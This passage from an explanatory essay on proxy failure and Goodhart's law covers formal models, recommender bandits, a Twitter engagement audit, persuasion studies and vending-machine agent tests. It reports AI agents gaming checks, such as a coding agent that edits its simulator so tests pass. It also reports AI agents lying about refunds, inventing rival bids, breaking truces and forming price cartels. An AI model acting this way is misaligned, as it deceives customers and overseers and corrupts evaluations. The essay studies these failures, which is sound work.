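| Clicks | Quality, clickbait | Yes | *c* = 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Clicks | All three | Yes or no | *t* = 10 | 50 | −30 |
| Value | Quality, clickbait | No | *c* = 10 | 20 | −10 |
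| Value | All three | No | *t* = 10 | 50 | −30 |
| Value | All three | Yes | *q* = 10 | 10 | +10 |

These results involve both target understanding and knowledge of what the system can do to raise clicks, which adds to its metric skill. Target understanding doesn't change the click-driven system's result, which falls from −10 to −30 only because the system learns a new trick. But a better world model would probably supply both kinds of knowledge. A system that learns how the site counts clicks and why people click will learn more about readers, and also more about how to fool them. Better understanding in this broad sense improves the value-driven system's result from −10 to +10 and worsens the click-driven system's from −10 to −30.

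The least informed click-driven system in the table does as well as the best value-driven one because it has only encountered quality content. This illustrates the skeptic's case, but the system is safe only until it finds clickbait, which it could quickly do by trial and error.

This result depends on the numbers. Suppose that tampering meant running software that clicks on the site's own pages. This would not harm readers directly, so each unit of tampering would not reduce value. A click-driven system that discovered it would then go from −10 to 0, which is better for readers, though the company would lose its only measure of how it was doing. More knowledge makes a proxy-driven system worse when the most effective tricks are also the most harmful, but not in every case.

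Real systems may not fit either pure aim. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent whose behavior depends partly on its evaluation, with weight *λ*, and partly on what its designers want, with weight 1 − *λ*. (This *λ* has nothing to do with the weight on harm in the medical example.) In the news example, a system with full target understanding would then maximize

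*λ* × clicks + (1 − *λ*) × value.

A unit of quality always scores 1, a unit of clickbait scores 3*λ* − 1, and a unit of tampering scores 8*λ* − 3. When *λ* is 0.6, clickbait scores 0.8, so the system prefers quality and produces a value of +10. Without target understanding it would have chosen clickbait, so understanding has prevented some harm. But tampering scores 1.8, so when the system discovers tampering, it drops quality and value falls to −30, although its aim and its knowledge of the target have not changed. Target understanding protects readers from both clickbait and tampering only when *λ* is below 0.5.

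Testing could therefore miss the problem. An overseer who saw the system reject clickbait would have good reason to think it cared about readers. It would care to some extent, but not enough to reject a more effective trick.

Wang and Huang conjecture that a similar switch happens as agents become more capable. Below some threshold, an agent puts all its resources into the work. Above it, the agent gains more by making the work harder to evaluate, and the designers may end up worse off with a more capable agent. The switch comes from diminishing returns on the work itself, so the agent does not have to discover anything. Wang and Huang have proved only the simpler result that agents neglect what the evaluation leaves out.

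### Ignorance and the forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional (through chance), extremal (at extreme values), causal (through the decision-maker's own action) and adversarial (through other agents). The role of ignorance varies considerably among them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A system that knows how noisy the police figures are can discount a district's high score by the right amount. But if the noise is the same everywhere, the correction doesn't change the ranking of the districts or the choice, so ignorance of the noise mostly affects how disappointed people are afterwards. This ignorance matters more when some figures are noisier than others, for instance because a district is so small that a few burglaries can move it from the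 top of the list to the bottom.

Extremal failure has two versions. In one, somebody has learned too simple a relationship from too little data, which is plain ignorance. In the other, the relationship really changes at high values, as when a gauge reads too low because the wind exceeds the speed it can handle. A system could then know the ordinary range perfectly and still go wrong outside it. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as especially worrying because the change often comes with little or no warning. The choice of ten units of clickbait is an extremal failure because the old data contained no clickbait.

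In causal failure, ignorance can explain why somebody keeps relying on a measure after its link to the goal breaks, but it does not break the link. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills. A large group of windmills slows the wind in the area, so earlier measurements of wind speed no longer hold, whether or not the planner expected this. Only a planner who did not expect it builds too many. The example reconciles two of their claims that seem to conflict, that causal failure requires no uncertainty or false belief and that it comes from missing causal knowledge or a lack of foresight.

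Adversarial failure requires a regulator who sets the metric and an agent who responds to it. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for a high metric, and the agent finds some cause of the metric that was "unobserved or constant" in the situation the regulator had studied. Here the company is the regulator and the click-driven system is the agent. Clickbait and tampering fit the description because both were constant at zero in the situation the company had studied. The system does the damage by using what it knows, and the company's lack of understanding makes this possible.

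By contrast, the value-driven system that trusts clicks uses them as its own guide to value and has no conflict with the company. It is in effect a regulator that has chosen a bad metric and misled itself, through a causal or extremal failure. Poor grounding in the AI is a natural explanation for this kind of mistake, but not for the cobra effect, where the agent has to know something that the regulator missed.

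### Metrics that leave out part of what people value

The best-known formal model of proxy failure, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), does not include an ignorant AI. It describes the world by *L* attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. They give a robot an objective that includes only *J* of these attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and the robot raises that objective as far as it can. In one example, a content platform cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its metric includes only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

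The proof works because the robot can trade a little of any unmentioned attribute that is above its minimum for a little more of something the metric counts. So if the robot settles anywhere, every unmentioned attribute must be at its minimum. On the platform, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best possible total of the attributes themselves is 20, with each at 5. A robot that weighs ad revenue and engagement quality equally takes each of them to about 7.1 and leaves the community with no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

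Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is compactness, which roughly means that, for any level of value, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

This result holds whatever method the robot uses to optimize and whatever it knows about people. A robot that understood community well-being better than any sociologist would still drive it to the minimum. By the causal test, the harm comes from the objective, which was incomplete because the people, with the instruments they had, could not write down everything they cared about.

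A lack of understanding matters to one of the repairs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, in which the robot must also leave every attribute the metric doesn't mention as it found it. If the robot does this, any gain on a well-designed metric is a real gain. But a robot cannot leave an attribute alone unless it can tell when it is affecting it, so a poorly grounded robot would do damage that a well-grounded one would avoid.

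Neth thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, value is the sum of two features, such as happiness and beauty, and the metric counts only happiness. Resources run out when 2^*x* + 2^*y* reaches 20, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Full optimization takes happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to 0. If a world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its value rises slightly from 4 to 4.25, even though the example satisfies compactness. The loss is limited because beauty cannot fall below 0. Compactness also excludes every scale of value with a lowest point, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

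He suggests replacing it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. This condition holds when some feature that the metric ignores is above its minimum today, and every possible world where that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, an academic department that counts publications might benefit overall from publishing more papers of slightly lower quality, but no number of papers would make up for all of them being worthless.

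Actual Balance is plausible for many things people care about, and it is easier to check than compactness. But the result only covers the long run, and Neth points out that the model mostly leaves out uncertainty, strategic behavior and events unrelated to the optimization. Such events could prevent the failure if the optimizer lacks the control to push the ignored features all the way down. This partly supports the skeptic, since a poorly grounded system may well lack that control. And because the model has no uncertainty, it cannot represent a system that is mistaken about what its metric means. The model therefore shows that proxy failure can happen without ignorance in the AI, but not that ignorance is harmless.

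Some bad metrics don't omit anything. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites Neth's suggestion that it is equally worth studying proxies that respond to every attribute, but in a simpler way than human values do. Clicks in the worked example are closer to this kind of proxy. Quality, clickbait and tampering all affect the number of clicks, but the metric counts clickbait and tampering as gains when they are losses.

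### Ignorance in the AI and ignorance in its overseers

Most of these models involve someone's ignorance, but often not the AI's. Christiano's contrast between understanding and trial and error was also about what people know. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates the two kinds of ignorance mathematically, by measuring how much information the AI's behavior reflects about its environment and how much information its objective contains about what the designers really want.

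In their account, the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". An AI that knows nothing about its environment is useless but safe. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and lies there. Catastrophe tends to follow when an AI knows its environment thoroughly and pursues an objective that contains too little information.

Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the designers would have to specify in case others prove impossible. If even a capable AI could bring about any given outcome in only one environment out of a million, the designers would have to specify about a million outcomes. The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is says nothing about any other, which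 is unrealistic. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of fallbacks would probably stay very large.

They also prove that some limited amount of optimization can do better than none, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The click-driven system follows the same pattern. It produces 0 if it does nothing, +10 if it knows only about quality, −10 once it knows about clickbait, and −30 once it knows about tampering.

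This is the strongest formal support for the skeptical view, because in this model the AI's ignorance keeps people safe. But the model's AI either knows nothing about its surroundings or knows enough to find the best possible policy, while real AI is well grounded in some areas and poorly grounded in others. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and has to minimize the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. It must understand software very well to do this, but it doesn't need to know what a blackout does to a hospital. Teaching it about hospitals would not help as long as it still had to minimize the number of outages.

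Informing the overseers can help even when informing the AI does not. Suppose the news company learns about clickbait and subtracts two clicks from the metric for each unit of it. The click-driven system then gains nothing from clickbait and returns to quality, so value rises from −10 to +10. The system understands the target no better than before and still aims to raise its metric. When it discovers tampering, value falls to −30 again and stays there until the company learns about tampering too.

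Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated corrections can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, if it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and if people keep choosing a metric made up of whatever matters most at the moment. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimization when things get worse, which requires overseers to know only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to tell when the effects are slow or when something else might be causing the change.

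Overseers also have more to check as an agent gains tools. Wang and Huang point out that each new tool may interact with all the tools the agent already has. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of the agent's behavior that anyone checks shrinks toward zero. They think scoring the job as a whole doesn't solve this, because it compresses everything into one number. They may overstate the problem, since many pairs of tools hardly interact, but their result holds as long as some fixed fraction of the pairs do interact.

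An AI that understands the target well could close part of this gap by telling its overseers what their metric misses. A system driven only by clicks has no reason to do this, and competition can remove the systems that would. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) simulates agents that divide their effort between a proxy and the goal behind it, and whose survival depends on how well they do on the proxy. Agents that care more about the goal become discouraged or drop out, and the population moves toward the proxy, faster when competition is more intense. In the worked example, the value-driven system that understands its readers gets 10 clicks while its click-driven rivals get 20 or 50, so a publisher that keeps whichever system gets the most clicks would replace it.

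## Can a system raise a metric without understanding what it stands for?

A publisher that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most clicks doesn't need to know why it won. This kind of simple search can replace a lot of understanding, because the publisher can measure what works instead of having to predict it. Similarly, an angler who has tried forty lures in one lake may know which of them catches trout without knowing anything about how trout see.

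### A recommender that learns by testing

Bandit algorithms automate this kind of search. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) describes an algorithm that picks a news article for each visitor, learns from the clicks, and aims to maximize total clicks in the long run.

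The simplest version is called epsilon-greedy. Suppose a site has two articles about a new cancer drug. One is a careful report that 4% of visitors would click on, and the other has a misleading headline that 6% would click on. The algorithm doesn't know these rates. It stores only how often it has shown each article and how many clicks each one received. For every visitor, it goes through the same steps:

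1. With a small probability epsilon, say 10%, it picks an article at random.
2. Otherwise, it picks the article with the highest click rate so far.
3. It records a 1 if the visitor clicks and a 0 if not.
4. It updates that article's click rate.

If the careful report has received 10 clicks in 200 views, its rate is 5%. One more view with a click makes that 11 in 201, or about 5.5%. Early luck can put the article with the lower true click rate ahead, but the random picks ensure that both are still shown. After about 950 views of each article, the two-point gap is twice as large as the typical random error, so the system is unlikely to rank them in the wrong order. A busy site could reach that many views in minutes. From then on, 95% of visitors see the misleading headline, because 90% get the current leader and half of the other 10% get it as a random pick.

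Nothing in this program represents what would do the reader good. It stores four numbers, all of them counts of views or clicks. If someone swapped the articles for two colored buttons with the same click rates, the algorithm would behave the same. It can't detect that readers went away with false hopes, because none of its numbers would change.

More advanced versions take account of who is visiting. *Personalized Web Search* (2015) gives the rule for one of them, called LinUCB. A list of numbers *x* describes the visitor and might include age, location and past reading. For each article *a*, the algorithm learns a set of weights *θₐ*, and it shows the article with the highest value of

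*x*ᵀ*θₐ* + *α*√(*x*ᵀ*Aₐ*⁻¹*x*).

The first term is the predicted click rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. *Aₐ* summarizes the visitors who have seen the article, and *α* scales the bonus. Suppose a familiar article has a predicted rate of 6% and a bonus of 0.5 percentage points, while a new one has a predicted rate of 4% and a bonus of 3 points. The algorithm shows the new article, because its total is 7% and the familiar one's is 6.5%, and learns from the result. In time it may learn that a visitor likes football stories, but it still has no variable for whether the stories were worth reading.

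An epsilon-greedy bandit shows some articles at random, so its click rates measure the effect of showing an article, not just a correlation. The bandit therefore gains sound causal knowledge about clicks without learning what clicks stand for.

A system with a fuller model of the world would not necessarily get more clicks. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that when a system chooses among options, using a world model's predictions can't beat the best rule for choosing directly from the same information, because the model calculates its predictions from that information. The theorem compares decision rules, not networks of equal size, so a world model might still make a good rule easier to find. But when feedback is plentiful, search can often find a good rule without a world model.

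### What Twitter's ranking showed people

The ranking systems of large platforms are far more complex than a two-article bandit, but they are built for similar goals. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how such a ranking affects people's timelines. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

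The tweets chosen for engagement were more divisive than those in the chronological timeline. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings varied in the chronological timeline. Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading tweets from the engagement timeline, people also felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD).

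Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On this measure, the engagement timeline did slightly better over all tweets, by 0.06 SD, but worse for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The proxy therefore seems to work passably for most tweets but fail for political ones, and a company that looked only at time spent would not discover this.

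The audit is good evidence that skill at raising a metric is enough to produce this pattern. It is weaker evidence that a lack of understanding caused it, because a ranking system built for engagement, like the click-driven system in the earlier worked example, could predict which tweets people would regret seeing and still show them.

Asking people what they want is also an imperfect measure. Milli and colleagues had each person rate roughly twenty tweets, then built a new timeline from the ones that person valued most. The new timeline contained less anger and partisanship, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The test is rough because each timeline drew on so few tweets, but it suggests that a survey used in place of clicks would still be a proxy.

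These figures may also overstate the harm. The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, in a group younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues note that experiments of up to three months with the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. But those experiments could not detect changes in what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, authors may learn to write angrier ones, which would then appear in the chronological timeline too.

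### Moloch's Bargain

Language models can go through the same kind of selection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. They use the title to mean competitive success at the cost of good behavior. In three separate tasks, the models wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

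The audience was also a language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty different characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most characters preferred and the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the thoughts of all twenty characters.

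Both methods usually made the messages more popular and less honest. The table gives the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected each kind of misbehavior.

| Behavior | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection fine-tuning | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection fine-tuning | Llama: text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
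| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from the last row. With text feedback, Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the same task, even though its posts also became slightly more popular, so a model can become more popular without posting more disinformation.

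The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, paired in another headline, come from different training methods. When El and Zou trained Llama by rejection fine-tuning, it beat its untrained version 56.3% of the time, and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it won 55.9% of the time and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%, or about one extra misleading pitch in every 300. These effects are small, but the rate of misbehavior rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behavior.

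El and Zou tested one case with human participants, and the gain in popularity held. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one written after. Participants preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training improved the metric, but it doesn't show whether people would still have preferred those pitches after learning which claims were false.

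The models had been given the facts, so missing facts do not explain the fabrications. One product description for a watch case did not say what the case was made of, but after text feedback the model advertised its "soft and flexible silicone material". A news article reported that at least 78 people had died in a bombing, but the trained model's post put the number at 80. El and Zou had also told the models to stay truthful.

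The audience, however, saw only the two messages and not the description or article behind them, so a false claim could win as easily as a true one. Small language models sometimes make things up even without this training, as the rates before training show. Some of these inventions please an audience, and training on the winners makes similar ones more common. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model may have had the information it needed to avoid the error, but nothing rewarded it for using that information.

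Learning to predict the audience's thoughts did not reduce misbehavior either. Averaged over the ten combinations, the rate of misbehavior rose by 0.95 percentage points with rejection fine-tuning and by 1.02 points with text feedback. Learning to predict what shoppers will think gives a model information about the proxy, but not about whether the watch case is really made of silicone.

### Where trial and error runs out

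These examples all have fast and plentiful feedback. The number of trials a search needs grows quickly as the differences it looks for get smaller. The bandit needed about 950 views of each article to tell a click rate of 4% from one of 6%. To tell 4% from 4.2% with the same confidence, it would need about 79,000. A news site can collect that many views, but a police force that wants to know which of two patrol schemes leaves residents more trusting can't test them in 79,000 cities.

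Testing also works only if results arrive faster than conditions change. News articles lose their appeal within hours, so a news recommender has to keep testing. When a city tests patrol schemes for a year at a time, the results may be out of date by the end, because a new drug has reached the streets, for instance, or fewer residents bother to call the police.

Two groups of theorems make the limit more precise. They concern agents that do well without fresh trials after conditions change or someone gives them a new goal.

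### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Its regret, *δ*, is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing or shifting the value of one variable. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain.

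Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent still chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of changes, its choices contain a complete causal model of everything that influences its score. This holds for almost all decision problems of this kind. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its choices still contain an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to *δ* while *δ* is small. The proof works by adjusting the mixture of changes until the agent's preferred decision flips. The points where it flips show how strongly one variable affects another.

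Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out what works. To make good decisions at once, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect the environment that determines its score. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk meets the second condition, but a police patrol does not, because it changes the crime it responds to. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

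*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment's rules stay the same while the goals vary. Suppose a robot can restart a faulty machine, and someone asks it to commit in advance to one of two goals: in 100 restarts, the machine works at most *k* times, or more than *k* times. If the robot is good at meeting such goals, it will choose "more than *k*" while *k* is low and switch when *k* reaches about the true number. A switch near 30 means that a restart works roughly 30% of the time. An observer who asks enough questions like this can reconstruct the environment's rules from the robot's choices alone.

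Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. Then for any event with true probability *P*, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 51, the error is at most about 0.11. For goals with 201 steps, the maximum is about half that. Competence over longer sequences of steps therefore requires a more accurate model.

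Under the same formula, an agent can still be seriously ignorant about rare events. If *P* is one in a thousand and the other numbers stay the same, the error can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times *P*. The agent could be very competent in ordinary conditions and badly wrong about how often its actions cause a riot or a blackout.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Even a perfect agent of this type reveals none of the environment's rules through its choices. The bandit, which looks one click ahead, is close to this case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that agents that perfectly maximize a single reward are an intermediate case. Their policies contain *n* log *m* bits of information about the world, where *n* is now the number of possible states and *m*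 is the number of actions. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. A full description of the same world could need four million probabilities.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Society meets none of these conditions well. Two later papers relax some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and requires competence at a narrower set of goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average, and proves that an agent with a partial view must keep a memory that separates situations with different futures.

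Nayebi adds two limits that matter for proxy failure. First, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things its goals never test. Second, an agent may know exactly how likely each result of each action is without knowing what would have happened to the same person under a different action. In the earlier example of two drugs with equal survival rates, such an agent could predict both rates perfectly without knowing which drug kills people who would otherwise have lived.

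A system that kept reported crime falling through recessions, new laws and changes in technology, without stopping to relearn, would almost certainly need a causal model of why people commit crimes and why residents report them. With such a model, it would no longer be poorly grounded about policing. This supports the earlier doubts about whether poorly grounded AI could carry out the later steps of the proxy-failure stories.

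But the required model only has to cover what influences the metric. Real crime and fear of the police influence reported crime, so a robust system would have to represent both. The model could leave out a policy's effects on people who never report anything, so a system that represents in detail how reported crime changes might still represent very little of the harm. The theorems also do not apply to a system that keeps retraining. A recommender with a million visitors a day can adapt to changes in public behavior without a causal model, as long as that behavior changes more slowly than the recommender learns.

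### Persuasion over minutes and over months

Persuasion is a useful test of how well short-term feedback predicts longer-term results, because researchers have measured it over both periods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The policy conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI's strategy was to give lots of information, which earlier research had found to work best.

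The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Some came back after another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but still lost.

The advantage seems to have come more from the number of claims the AI made than from insight into people. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. Anyone who selected chatbots by their immediate effect on opinion would therefore favor those that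 make more claims, and would have little warning if those claims became less accurate.

Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their opinions five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

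Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested chatbot persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They assigned 3,160 people to groups that used a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguing shifted opinions by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is a change of 1 percentage point compared with 21.

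The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the secret persuader had to wait for the subject to come up, so most people probably heard few of its arguments. Chatbots outside the laboratory have the same problem, since they can't make people sit through a debate. Neither experiment tested a system that adjusted its methods over the eight weeks or ten months by watching what worked. Such a system might do better, but it would have to learn from much weaker signals, and an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people to detect.

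Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results from persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. A shift of one or two points would be hard to spot in an election, so the lack of visible effects is mainly evidence against very large ones.

These results weaken Christiano's example of Bob the voter. Bob's agreement at the end of a chat is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how he will vote months later. A campaign that chose its chatbot by end-of-chat opinions might record a gain of about 13 points but keep only 2 of them until election day. The metric's failure would protect Bob, because the campaign would be much worse at manipulating him than the 13-point gain implied.

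Bob has less protection when he acts before the effect wears off. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity already had the money from the first. Purchases and clicks also remain after the effect fades, and they are among the easiest results for a search to count.

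## Does better understanding reduce the harm or increase it?

Money in a bank account is as easy to count as clicks or donations, so it is a convenient metric for testing AI agents. Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has put a series of language models in charge of vending machine businesses, most of them simulated, and told the models to make a profit. The models have become far more capable over that time, but the goal has hardly changed. Profit is the proxy, and the target is a business that its owner could defend, which includes paying the refunds it owes and obeying competition law.

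### The muddled shops of 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first simulation, in which agents had to manage stock, place orders, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run goes on for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so memory limits probably don't explain them.

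The shop that could not keep to its own decision about discount codes was a real one, a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month and lost money. Claude told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. At one point it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

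Most of these mistakes lowered the metric itself. Customers benefited from the cheap cubes, and the overseers could see the losses in the balance. The skeptics expect a poorly grounded system to fail this way.

False beliefs were not the only cause. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training Claude to be helpful, which made it decide things like a friend who wants to be nice. Wanting to be nice is closer to an aim than to a gap in knowledge, and it cost the shop money while protecting its customers.

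In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools and instructions, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second Claude agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds.

The agents were still naive. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Then a colleague told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts, and the chief executive dropped the plan. This case nearly passes the causal test described earlier, since little changed except what the agents knew.

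### The profitable shops of 2026

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. Its instructions say that only its final bank balance counts. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers write in for refunds.

Some models still failed because they were too trusting. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have closed, and bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with an average balance of $8,017.59. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it achieved this partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and by lying to suppliers about its past purchases.

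In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record by averaging $11,182 in the solo test. It broke agreements in a different test, the Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. News reports often combine the two results, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) does. The Japanese site TechFeed gives the Arena balances as about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

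Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals in the Arena, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also invented rival bids in negotiations with suppliers. Over six games it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one of those games, it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game if it played the same six, and still finished ahead of Opus 5. So Opus 5 didn't need to withhold refunds to compete, even on its own metric.

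At one point Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar arrangements anyway. The onion traders had stopped when they learned about the law. Opus 5 already knew about it, so more legal knowledge would not have helped.

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study a wider range of models. They had 20 commercial models run the simulated business, some alone and some in groups of four, and neither told them to cut corners nor forbade it. Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. Three of them formed a price cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which fell apart when one member caught another undercutting. Soltes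 says that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it to maximize profit.

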